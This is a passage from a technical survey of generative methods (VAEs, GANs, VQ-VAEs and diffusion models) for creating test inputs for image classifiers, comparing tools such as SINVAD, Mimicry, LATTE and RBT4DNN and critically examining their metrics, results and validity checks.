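The fitness function is infinite for every candidate in the seed's class, so it cannot guide the search until a candidate's class changes. Maryam and colleagues' function, by contrast, falls gradually as the score of a second class approaches that of the seed's class. The search therefore relies on some early candidates being classified differently from the seed. With 400 latent numbers, the initial noise has a length of about 20, as long as a typical draw from the prior, so most early candidates are far from the seed and the search then moves back towards it.

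The search should end just across the decision boundary. Kang and colleagues first checked this with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. They repeated the prediction with different neurons switched off and added up the standard deviations of the class scores. If half the runs gave "4" with certainty and the other half "9", the sum would be about 1. In the later article, they instead measured the gap between the two highest class scores, which is close to zero at the decision boundary.

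| Measure | Dataset | SINVAD images | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability under dropout | MNIST | 0.7456 | 0.1365 |
| Variability under dropout | Labelled CIFAR-10 | 0.7853 | 0.0202 |
| Gap between the top two scores | MNIST | 0.0638 | 0.9957 |
| Gap between the top two scores | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1330 | 0.9186 |
| Gap between the top two scores | ImageNet-32 | 0.0423 | 0.1953 |

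The workshop paper labels its second row CIFAR-10, but its description of the experiments mentions only MNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, so the row probably refers to SVHN. The contrast is weaker for ImageNet-32, a copy of ImageNet with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, because the classifier already had low confidence on ordinary test images.

The images are clearly near the decision boundary, which is what the fitness function was designed to reward. But many of the published examples look partway between two digits, so a person has to judge whether they count as failures.

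### Differential testing in the latent space

With a small change to the fitness function, SINVAD can search for images on which two networks, A and B, disagree:

f(x) = ∞ if A(x) = B(x₀), and m·|E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise,
with m = 2 + A_c(x) − B_c(x).

Here c is the class that B assigns to the seed, and A_c(x) and B_c(x) are the networks' scores for c on the new image. For a new image at a distance of 10, if A gives c a score of 0.1 and B gives it 0.9, then m is 1.2 and the fitness is 12. If both give it 0.1, then m is 2 and the fitness is 20, which is worse. The factor therefore favours images that A no longer assigns to the original class but B still does.

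The formula does not guarantee a disagreement, however, because it never requires B to keep its answer. An image at a distance of 5 on which both networks score class c at 0.1 has a fitness of 10, better than the real disagreement at a distance of 10. Testers should therefore check separately that the networks' final answers differ.

Kang and colleagues compared a nine-layer network with VGG-19 on SVHN. They showed a few of the images they found but did not count how many they found. They suggest that a tester might notice, for example, that many of the images have grey backgrounds and infer that one network has trouble with such backgrounds. They describe the results as far from conclusive.

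### The class escape rate

SINVAD can also search for a particular wrong class. The fitness is then infinite unless the network gives the image the target class, and many searches end without finding any such image. The share of searches that succeed is the class escape rate. Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 searches for every pair of MNIST digits and set the results beside the network's errors on the ordinary test set. A selection of pairs gives an idea of the range:

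| Seed | Target | Successful searches out of 1,000 | Test images misread this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 975 | 6 of 1,009 |
| 4 | 9 | 940 | 7 of 982 |
| 1 | 3 | 925 | 3 of 1,135 |
| 0 | 1 | 182 | 0 of 980 |
| 7 | 6 | 166 | 0 of 1,028 |

The test set contains too few errors to rank the pairs well, while the escape rates differ widely. Kang and colleagues say that the rates roughly match how similar the digits look, and for 4 and 9 they do. But searches for a 3 succeeded at least 615 times out of 1,000 from every other digit, even from 1, which does not look much like a 3. The rate therefore also seems to depend on how easily the search reaches the target class from any starting digit. A search counts as successful even if the image ends up far from its seed, which may explain some of these high rates.

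To test whether the escape rate could reveal a real defect, Kang and colleagues mixed up training labels between pairs of digits that networks rarely confuse (0/1, 2/5 and 6/7). For each pair, they trained networks with various proportions α of the labels mixed, and measured how far the escape rate rose above that of a network trained on correct labels. They did the same with three pairs of classes that are unlikely to be confused, such as airliners and dogs, in a ten-class version of ImageNet-32. The table gives the correlation of each measure with α.

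| Dataset | Labels mixed | Escape rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Up to 10% | 0.877 | 0.525 |
| MNIST | 20% or more | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-32 | Up to 10% | 0.829 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-32 | 20% or more | 0.911 | 0.930 |

When few labels were wrong, the escape rate tracked the labeling problem much more closely than the test error did. A plausible reason is that a few wrong labels shift the decision boundary without moving it past any test images, and a search that crosses the boundary can detect that shift. When many labels were wrong, the test error tracked the problem about as well as the escape rate did.

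The method would be harder to use in practice. The experiment subtracts the escape rate of a network trained on correct labels, but a developer who suspects bad labels usually has no such network. Without one, the developer can't tell whether an escape rate of 40% is a warning or is normal for that pair of classes. The method also takes hundreds of searches per pair, and a dataset with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs. It is more practical for checking a few dangerous confusions.

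### What people saw in the images

Kang and colleagues asked people to rate images from SINVAD and from two adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the pixels in the direction that raises the network's error, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) searches for a very small change to the pixels. The researchers used 100 seeds from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. From each seed, SINVAD made an image near the boundary between the seed's class and another class, and each attack then made one near the boundary between the same two classes. Including the seeds, this gave 400 images per dataset.

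About 300 people took part for each dataset, each rating ten images from every method and three real ones. For every image, they rated its resemblance to the seed's class and to the other class, both from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

5 − |rating for the other class − rating for the seed's class|.

Ratings of 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" give a score of 1, the lowest possible. Ratings of 3 for both give a score of 5, the highest.

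SINVAD's images had the highest confusion scores. The effect size (Cliff's delta) relative to FGSM, the more confusing of the two attacks, was 0.259 for digits and 0.297 for letters. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen SINVAD score is higher than a randomly chosen FGSM score, minus the probability that it is lower. Without ties, 0.259 would mean that SINVAD's score is higher in 63% of such comparisons, a modest difference. People also took longer over SINVAD's digits, 7.20 seconds compared with 6.90 for FGSM, but that effect was tiny. For letters, the difference in time was not statistically significant.

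A picture of static would also get a high confusion score, because people would rate it 1 for both classes. Kang and colleagues therefore added the two ratings together and called the sum acceptability:

| Source of the images | Digits (MNIST) | Letters (EMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| FGSM | 6.15 | 6.38 |
| C&W | 6.24 | 6.49 |
| Real images | 6.24 | 6.44 |

The scores are nearly equal, and an image of static would score only 2, so most of SINVAD's images were evidently not meaningless. However, the sum of the two ratings does not always distinguish a clear digit from a misshapen one, since a perfect 7 rated 5 and 1 gets the same score as a scrawl rated 3 and 3. Raters were never asked directly whether an image looked like real handwriting.

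Kang and colleagues conclude that SINVAD's search space is closer to human perception than pixel space is. The results support this, though the comparison with the two attacks favoured SINVAD, because those attacks are designed to fool a network without changing how an image looks. The result is also a drawback for testers, because an image that confuses people is a poor test of whether a network is wrong. When an attack leaves a 7 looking like a 7, the correct answer is still clear.

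### Choosing the VAE

Any detail that the VAE loses is also missing from the test images it generates. Kang and colleagues measured this loss by encoding and decoding the dataset's test images without changing their latent vectors, then checking how many the classifier still got right. With very few latent dimensions, the VAEs preserved ordinary digits but not unusual ones. One unusual 7 was reconstructed as a 3, a 9 or a 4, depending on the model. From about ten latent dimensions upwards, accuracy varied by no more than ten percentage points, and it fell again when there were more latent dimensions than pixels. Simple fully connected VAEs did slightly better than convolutional ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Kang and colleagues recommend a simple VAE for such data and, once accuracy has levelled off, a smaller latent space because it is quicker to search.

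Photographs need a stronger VAE. A ten-class ImageNet-32 classifier was right on 67.4% of the original images, but its accuracy fell to 32.6% when a simple VAE encoded and decoded them, and to 59.5% with a very deep VAE. Training the very deep VAE can take up to 99 GB of graphics memory, and even with this model, encoding and decoding alone lowered accuracy by about eight points. A tester should check that the network still classifies the decoded seed correctly, because otherwise the VAE alone may have caused the failure.

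### A VAE that supplies the label

SINVAD's VAE produces images without labels. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) used a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder also receive the class. After training, the tester chooses a class and a latent vector, and the decoder generates an image of that class. If the tester chooses the digit 5, the image's expected label is 5, so the test needs no seed image. As Kang and colleagues point out, such a model is less suited to generating images between two classes.

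Training an ordinary VAE pushes the latent vectors of the dataset towards the prior, but the two distributions may still differ, so a vector drawn from the prior may land in a region with few training images. Byun and colleagues also addressed this problem, by training a second VAE on the latent vectors of the first. To make an image, the program draws a vector from the second model's prior, decodes it into a latent vector for the first model, and decodes that into an image.

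The study compared two ways of finding failures. Random sampling drew vectors from the prior until the network had assigned 1,000 distinct images a class other than the intended one. The second method, particle swarm optimisation, moved a group of candidate vectors through the latent space, pulling each towards the best points found so far. This search favoured vectors close to the origin and images for which the network's predictions varied under dropout. People then discarded the failures that looked unrealistic or did not match their label.

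| Dataset and method | Images generated | Time | Failures | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 1,000 | 310 |
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 1,000 | 663 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 1,000 | 542 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 1,000 | 687 |

The search needed far fewer images, but measuring the variation under dropout takes many runs of the network per image. On MNIST, the search took about 3.5 seconds of computing time per valid failure, compared with 0.5 for random sampling. Byun and colleagues conclude that random sampling was better, at least with this fitness function. The preference for vectors near the origin may not have helped either, because the prior hardly ever produces such vectors. With the 32 latent dimensions of these models, a typical draw has a length of about 5.7.

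The random samples also show that testing selects for a generator's mistakes. On MNIST, people rejected 337 of the 1,000 failures. These were only about one in 900 of all the images generated, and most of the others may have been fine. They still made up a third of the failures, because a classifier is very likely to give a different answer when an image does not show its intended digit. Checking took people 1.7 seconds per image, or 28 minutes for 1,000, much longer than generating them.

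### Blur and missing kinds of image

VAEs tend to produce blurred images. The encoder maps each image to a cloud of latent vectors, and neighbouring clouds overlap, so the decoder may have to turn the same vector into several slightly different pictures. If the edge of a stroke falls on column 10 in half of them and on column 11 in the other half, a grey edge across both columns gives the smallest average squared error. Byun and colleagues reduced the blur by adjusting the decoder's tolerance for pixel error during training, whereas most VAEs fix it in advance. Their digits and clothes were crisp, but their CIFAR-10 photographs were often too blurred to recognise. They abandoned testing with these photographs and with a set of runway images for aircraft that steer themselves on the ground. Blur, like an artificial-looking rendering, can cause a network to fail for a reason unrelated to the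 content of the picture. Later tools therefore search other kinds of generative model, often with SINVAD as a baseline.

The two projects also reached different conclusions about the size of the latent space. Kang and colleagues found that size hardly mattered above ten dimensions, whereas Byun and colleagues found that using the smallest size that preserved image quality was key to generating valid tests. The difference may come from how they tested. Decoding the latent vectors of real images avoids the gaps between those vectors, but a search or a random draw can land in the gaps, and unnecessary dimensions make this more likely.

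A VAE also reproduces the gaps in its training data. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a face dataset contains few people of a certain ethnicity or gender, so the VAE will rarely generate such faces and a search may miss errors that affect these people. The MNIST results of Byun and colleagues may reflect the same problem. Their classifier got 0.85% of the real validation images wrong but only about 0.33% of the randomly generated ones, which suggests that the generator produced difficult digits less often than people write them. On Fashion-MNIST the two rates were closer, at 7.3% and 8.2%.

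Byun and colleagues see their method as a complement to transformations such as rain and fog. A VAE interpolates between its training images, while a transformation can add a condition that none of them show.

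## GANs, discrete codes and diffusion models as search spaces

A VAE gives the tester a space to search, but it blurs photographs. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), vector-quantised VAEs (VQ-VAEs) and diffusion models can produce sharper images. They also differ in what a search can change and whether it can start from a real image.

| Generator | What the search changes | Starting from a real image | Control over the change | Cost |
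|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | The input vector, or the values inside the network | No encoder, so the search usually starts from a generated image | Early layers change shapes, late layers change colours | Each image is quick, but a search may need thousands |
| VQ-VAE | Vectors that must match entries in a fixed list | The encoder accepts it, with some loss of detail | Limited by the entries in the list | Low |
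| Diffusion model | The starting noise, the text prompt or the model's weights | Add noise to the image, then remove it | Easy to describe in words, but often imprecise | High, because each image takes many steps |

### How a GAN learns

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a random vector z into an image. The discriminator D looks at real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training changes the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

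V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second over random vectors z. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.1 of being real, the image contributes log 0.9 ≈ −0.11. If the generator improves the image until the probability is 0.8, the contribution falls to log 0.2 ≈ −1.61.

GAN training discourages blurred edges because they would help the discriminator identify generated images. But a GAN may never generate some kinds of image found in the training set, a fault known as mode dropping.

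A conditional GAN, like a conditional VAE, also takes the expected label as input. To start from a particular photograph, the tester has to search for a vector that reproduces it, often only approximately.

### Changing the generator's internal features

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, tested ImageNet classifiers with BigGAN, a conditional GAN with 18 layers. Instead of changing only the input vector, they added an adjustment pᵢ to the output of each of the first six layers:

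oᵢ = gᵢ(oᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ

Here gᵢ is the generator's i-th layer and oᵢ is its adjusted output. The early layers mostly determine which objects appear and where, so a small adjustment to their output can move a dog across a lawn or change the sky behind a castle.

The search starts from a generated image that the classifier gets right, with every adjustment at zero. It then follows the gradient to lower

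L(p) = (highest score of any class except t) − (score of t) + c,

where t is the wrong class the tester wants and c is a safety margin. With c = 0.2, a score of 0.55 for t and 0.30 for the next class give L = −0.05. The search stops once L is negative, because the wrong class then leads by more than the margin. This takes white-box access and an average of 0.8 minutes per test. All of the 1,000 images that Dunn and colleagues measured were further from their seeds in pixel distance than pixel attacks normally allow.

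To check whether such tests reveal a known fault, they trained eight classifiers on deliberately biased data. One learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. They generated 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and counted those in which the biased feature visibly changed as expected.

| Injected fault | Tests showing it, first class to second | Tests showing it, second class to first |
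|---|---|---|
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Orange if leaves are present, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |

Dunn and colleagues suspect that the search rarely added leaves to lemons because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves. The figures also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who knew which feature to look for in the images. A developer looking for an unknown fault would have to notice the pattern without that knowledge.

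They also found at least 200 failures for each pair of classes in EfficientNet-B4, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time, but these did not point to any simple feature. To see whether pixel attacks expose the same weaknesses, they ran the tests on two networks trained to resist such attacks. These classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-attack images correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the BigGAN images, which suggests that the two methods find different faults. However, people in the group's earlier study judged that only about 80% of the generated tests had kept their seed's label, so some of the apparent errors were probably correct answers.

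### Mimicry and StyleGAN's layers

StyleGAN makes it easier to control image features separately. A mapping network turns the random vector into an intermediate latent vector, w, which has a separate part for each layer of the network that generates the image. In StyleGAN2, the first three parts mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Combining the early parts from a blue car with the last parts from a white lorry would ideally produce a white car.

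Weißl and colleagues use this structure in Mimicry, a black-box tool that looks for images on a classifier's decision boundary:

1. The tester chooses a class, such as "5". The tool generates random 5s until the classifier gets one right, and keeps its latent vector w₀.
2. The tool finds the class with the second-highest score, perhaps "6", and generates an example of it with latent vector w_t.
3. It chooses a weight κ between 0 and 1 for each layer and mixes the two vectors: w' = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w_t.
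4. It draws the image for w', runs the classifier and scores the result.
5. An evolutionary algorithm uses the scores to choose new weights, and the tool returns to step 3. If another class moves into second place, the target can change.

The second most probable class is a sensible target because the classifier already gives it a higher probability than any other alternative. With a separate weight for each layer, the tool can take the shape of the 6 but little of its stroke texture, or the reverse.

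If s₁ is the score of the original class and s₂ that of the target, the confidence-balance objective is

|s₁ − s₂| / (s₁ + s₂).

Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 give 0.33, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. The search minimises this value, although the paper's text describes it as rising when the scores become more equal. The formula gives 0 even when both classes score 0.05 and a third scores 0.90, so a low value does not guarantee that the image is on the intended boundary. A second objective rewards mixing weights that differ from those already tried.

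Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD, the VAE search, and DeepJanus, which edits digits as curves. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a WideResNet classifier for each, but ran DeepJanus only on the first three. Every tool searched for ten boundary images per class and could use up to 15,000 predictions for each. On ImageNet they tested only the first ten of the 1,000 classes, which are seven fish and three birds, at 128 by 128 pixels.

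Boundary distance measures how far the class scores are from an exact tie of 0.5 each. Scores of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, for example, give a distance of 0.075. Mimicry's images were closer to a tie than those of the other tools on every dataset, although its lead over SINVAD on MNIST was not statistically significant.

The escape ratio is the share of final images whose original class is no longer among the classifier's top two predictions. The table compares it with the judgements of about 20 people per dataset, who selected every class they recognised in an image.

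| Dataset | Escape ratio: Mimicry | Escape ratio: SINVAD | People saw the original class: Mimicry | People saw the original class: SINVAD | People saw any class: Mimicry | People saw any class: SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 46.0% | 36.0% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 41.7% | 27.2% | 94.4% | 75.7% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 24.0% | 13.4% | 86.5% | 67.3% |
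| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | 47.0% | 25.5% | 80.3% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | 18.8% | 24.3% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Mimicry stayed near the intended boundary much more reliably than SINVAD on the harder datasets. Part of the gap comes from SINVAD's stopping rule, which ended its searches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as early as it could. Mimicry was also much slower, taking about 80 seconds per 15,000 predictions on the four simpler datasets and 413 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 3 to 8 seconds for SINVAD.

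The human ratings show that people and the classifier can interpret the same image differently. On MNIST, people saw the original digit in 46% of Mimicry's images and the target digit in 42%, which is about what a tester would expect halfway between two digits. On ImageNet, they saw the original class in 19% and the target in 6%, although they recognised some class in 71%. The classifier therefore gave similar scores to two animals in many images where people saw neither. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten images per tool and dataset.

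As with SINVAD's images, a tester still has to decide which of these count as failures.

### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

GAN users often improve their images by moving each latent vector towards the average vector, w̄. This is truncation, and its formula is

w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Each latent vector keeps a fraction ψ of its distance from the average, so ψ = 1 leaves it unchanged and ψ = 0.6 keeps 60% of the distance. Lowering ψ tends to make the images more realistic, because the generator was trained more on vectors near the average. It also makes the images more alike, because the vectors move closer together. At ψ = 0 they would all be the same.

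Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects a search for failures. They used StyleGAN2 to mix each seed with an example of a rival class, then used a binary search to find the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's prediction. They tried fixed values of the truncation parameter ψ from 1 to 0.5, and an adaptive version that lowered ψ separately for each seed until it was usable.

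They also tried a simpler method without mixing, called first-flip, which lowers ψ in steps until the prediction changes.

For each setting, two assessors judged whether 25 images that had changed the prediction were still valid examples of their original class. The diversity column gives the average perceptual difference between pairs of valid images, so higher values mean more varied tests.

| Dataset | Setting | Valid failures out of 25 | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 seeds tried |
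|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | First-flip | 19 | 0.156 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No truncation | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adaptive | 22 | 0.214 | 13.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | First-flip | 25 | 0.227 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
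| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | First-flip | 16 | 0.386 | 6.0 |

The last column is the number of valid failures divided by the number of seeds tried, although the paper calls it the fault rate and defines it as the share of valid images that the classifier gets wrong. It therefore measures the yield of the search, not the classifier's error rate.

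On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a ψ of 0.6 roughly doubled the yield but reduced diversity. Lowering ψ to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 raised the yield further, to 13.5 per 100 seeds, but cut diversity to 0.338. On Fashion-MNIST, fixed truncation reduced diversity without a clear gain in yield. The adaptive version saved many seeds on the two greyscale datasets but hardly any on CIFAR-10.

Merabishvili and colleagues conclude that first-flip is the most efficient method, but this holds only for Fashion-MNIST; mixing with ψ = 0.6 had a higher yield on the other two datasets. With 25 images per setting and two assessors, small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. A tester should try a few values of ψ on each new dataset instead of always using 0.6.

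### LATTE and discrete codes

A VQ-VAE has an encoder and a decoder like an ordinary VAE, but the decoder accepts only vectors from a learned list, the codebook. The encoder turns an image into a grid of short vectors, and the model replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry before decoding. For example, if the codebook contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the model replaces (0.7, 0.2) with (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.1) with (0, 0).

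This replacement keeps each vector within the set that the decoder has learned to use. It also makes control coarser, since a small step from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.1) does not change the image. The picture can still be invalid, because familiar pieces can form a meaningless arrangement.

Duan and colleagues built LATTE on a VQ-VAE with 512 codebook entries. For each test, the tool does the following:

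1. It encodes a seed, such as a 4, and an example of another class, such as a 9. The second image is the anchor.
2. It moves the seed's latent vectors part of the way towards the anchor's: z' = z_seed + (E/10)·(z_anchor − z_seed). The default step size is E = 3, or 30% of the way.
3. It replaces each moved vector with the nearest codebook entry.
4. It decodes the result and runs the classifier.

LATTE gets its variety from thousands of anchors, each of which sends the seed in a different direction, so it can process large batches at once without a search loop or fitness function. The table compares it with SINVAD and Mimicry on the same 100 seeds per dataset. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the features of the seed and those of the new image, as computed by DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

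| Dataset and classifier | Measure | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | Changed predictions | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| | Seconds | 11.8 | 38.3 | 8.7 |
| | Drift (whole dataset) | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Changed predictions | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| | Seconds | 13.5 | 41.8 | 9.6 |
| | Drift (whole dataset) | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Changed predictions | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
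| | Seconds | 72.3 | 198.4 | 51.3 |
| | Drift (whole dataset) | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

LATTE was the fastest tool, changed the most predictions and stayed closest to the seeds. The times are for 10,000 images and exclude training the generators. Duan and colleagues generated 10,000 variants of each seed but do not make clear whether the counts are totals or averages per seed. The MNIST count of 2,982 could therefore be 0.3% of all the variants or 30% of those made from a typical seed.

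The paper counts every changed prediction as a failure, even if the image now shows a different digit. If a step towards a 9 closes the top of a 4, a classifier that correctly answers "9" fails the test. Low drift doesn't rule this out, and the evaluation includes no human labels. This way of counting also favours LATTE over Mimicry, whose objective is a tie between two classes and doesn't reward changing the image beyond that point.

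Encoding and decoding alone can also change some predictions, as they did with SINVAD's VAEs. A tester could measure this by running LATTE with E = 0, but the published comparison of step sizes starts at E = 1. Between E = 1 and E = 5, the number of changed predictions rose and began to level off at E = 3 or 4, while drift kept rising. From E = 3 to E = 5, drift rose from 0.11 to about 0.29 on MNIST and from 0.07 to just under 0.18 on ImageNet. Beyond E = 5, the images resembled the anchor more than the seed. Duan and colleagues chose E = 3 as a compromise. Their figures for that setting conflict, with over 4,300 changed predictions for the LeNet-5 network in the step-size experiment and 2,875 in the main comparison.

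The differential tests are another reason for caution. On SVHN, LATTE's two networks disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 generated images. Their accuracies on real test images are 96.17% and 95.57%, and at least one network must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 8.3% of the real images. The difference may arise because LATTE is very good at finding weak spots, or because many of its images no longer show one clear digit. Only human labels could show how much each explanation contributes.

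### How diffusion models generate images

To teach a diffusion model to remove noise, the training program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. At a_t = 0.9, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise has a weight of 0.32. At a_t = 0.1, these weights are swapped. The network receives x_t, t and usually a text description, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network estimates. Many models do this in the latent space of an autoencoder, which takes less computation than working on every pixel, and then decode the result.

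A tester can vary a real photograph by adding noise up to some level t and then removing it. The picture hardly changes when t is low, but may lose its original content when t is high. They can also change the prompt, but words describe positions and sizes imprecisely.

The many steps slow down a long search. At one second per image, Mimicry's budget of 15,000 predictions would take more than four hours for a single candidate. An alternative is to make the model generate the right kind of image from the start, so that random sampling is enough.

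### Tests from written requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates images from written requirements. One requirement, based on Virginia's driving code, is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The "if" clause is the precondition, which describes the images to generate. The rest is the postcondition, which serves as the oracle, so the test doesn't need a label inherited from a seed image. The test fails if the network's acceleration output is above zero.

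The method has three steps:

1. A program labels the training images with the terms used in the requirements, such as "within 10 metres". For driving scenes it reads the terms from a graph of the road and vehicles. For animals it asks a vision-language model yes-or-no questions.
2. The images that meet the precondition serve to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Only a small set of added weights changes, which takes between 50 and 85 minutes per requirement on one A100 processor.
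3. The fine-tuned model generates images from the precondition, and the network under test processes them.

The fine-tuning is necessary. When Mozumder and colleagues gave the original Flux the same kind of driving prompt, it produced convincing roads, but the camera height varied and some cars drove the wrong way.

Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 requirements for digits, faces and simulated driving. According to automatic checks, 91.9% of the generated images met their preconditions, and the networks broke 17 requirements at least once. For the ten cases in which more than a tenth of the tests failed, several of the researchers inspected 30 failures each. They report false positive rates below 11.5%, but this is the share of all tests that failed on an unsuitable image. The share of failures that are false, which a tester usually needs to know, can be much higher.

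For example, one driving requirement is that the car must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The reported false positive rate was 11.3%, but all 30 inspected failures showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The generator had not learned the distance properly. Mozumder and colleagues removed training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the model again. Only one test in 1,000 then failed, and that image also broke the precondition. This requirement is still among the 17, although the experiment found no real fault.

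Another requirement is that the car must slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network failed it very often, but in the failing images the light was far down the road. The researchers suggest adding a distance to the requirement. Here the test found a badly worded requirement, which is useful to a developer, rather than a fault in the network.

The method can also use deliberately weak requirements. One requirement for ImageNet is that a classifier must assign one of the 59 bird labels to any animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs. Three recent classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests for this and three similar requirements. A classifier that confuses two kinds of sparrow would still pass, so a failure is more serious than an ordinary classification error, provided that the image really shows a bird.

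### Newer methods

Fine-tuning a model for each requirement needs enough suitable training images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, which needs no specially prepared dataset. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that sets or adjusts the weights of another, to adapt a diffusion model to each test image. The paper reports that HyNeA produces realistic images and finds more informative failures than existing generative tools.

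*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that helps testers interpret latent features, which have no names. Detect changes one feature at a time and records whether the output of the network under test shifts. A vision-language model then describes what changed in the image, such as its background. Chen reports that convolutional networks and transformers relied on different shortcuts, and that Detect found faults that accuracy figures had not revealed. The descriptions may be wrong because they also come from a neural network. A tester can check one by changing only the named feature, in a photograph or a rendered scene, and running the network under test again.

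## Whether generated inputs are valid and keep their label

A changed prediction is evidence of a fault only if the generated image belongs to the network's domain and the expected answer is still correct. A tool can generate images that often meet one of these conditions but rarely the other. The table shows the four combinations for a handwritten-digit classifier, where the seed is a 5 and the tester expects the answer "5".

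| In the domain? | Is "5" still correct? | Example | If the network gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The 5 leans slightly further to the right | The network is wrong |
| Yes | No | The lower curve has closed, so the digit is now a clear 6 | "6" is correct, and the oracle is wrong |
| No | Yes | A 5 printed in a decorative font | The network is wrong, but about an image it was not built for |
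| No | No | Static | No answer would be correct |

A valid image need not be realistic. Riccio and Tonella point out that a heavily edited photograph of a dog may look unreal but still clearly show an animal. The printed 5 is valid if the domain is all digits, but not if it is only handwritten ones. Driving tests offer a clearer example of the third combination, since some of the roads that DeepJanus generated had bends too sharp to build. The car should still stay in its lane on such a road, but the developer learns little about real driving if it doesn't.

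### A generative model as validator

People are slow at checking validity, so Dola and colleagues automated the check with a VAE trained on the same images as the network under test. For each pixel, the VAE's decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation. Their program encodes and decodes a test image, then calculates how probable the original pixels are given those means and standard deviations. An image similar to the training images should get a high probability, so the program rejects any image whose probability is below a threshold.

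To set the threshold, they needed examples of invalid images. They used pictures of clothing for the MNIST validator and CIFAR-10 photographs for the SVHN one, then chose the threshold with the highest F-measure:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of rejected images that are outsiders, and R is the share of outsiders that the validator rejects. The MNIST validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and wrongly accepted 1.42% of the clothing images. For SVHN, these error rates were 2.4% and 6.19%.

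They then checked the output of three testing tools on eight classifiers: *DeepXplore*; DLFuzz, which adds noise but keeps the image close to its seed; and DeepConcolic, which combines test runs with a symbolic analysis of the network. On average, the validator rejected 42% of the images.

The validator's rejection rate varied widely. It rejected every input DeepConcolic generated. For the MNIST classifiers, it rejected over 90% of the images that DeepXplore made by changing a rectangle, but under 1% of those with scattered dark squares. With DeepXplore's lighting rule, it rejected 94% of the images for one MNIST classifier, 63% for another and under 1% for the remaining two.

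Invalid images can also inflate coverage. In an ordinary program, an invalid input mostly runs the code that checks inputs, so it adds little coverage of the rest of the program. A neural network has no separate part for checking inputs, and static activates many of the same neurons as a digit does. In LeNet-1, a hundred valid images from *DeepXplore* activated 36 of the 52 neurons, and adding a hundred invalid ones raised the total to 42. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore collect invalid images.

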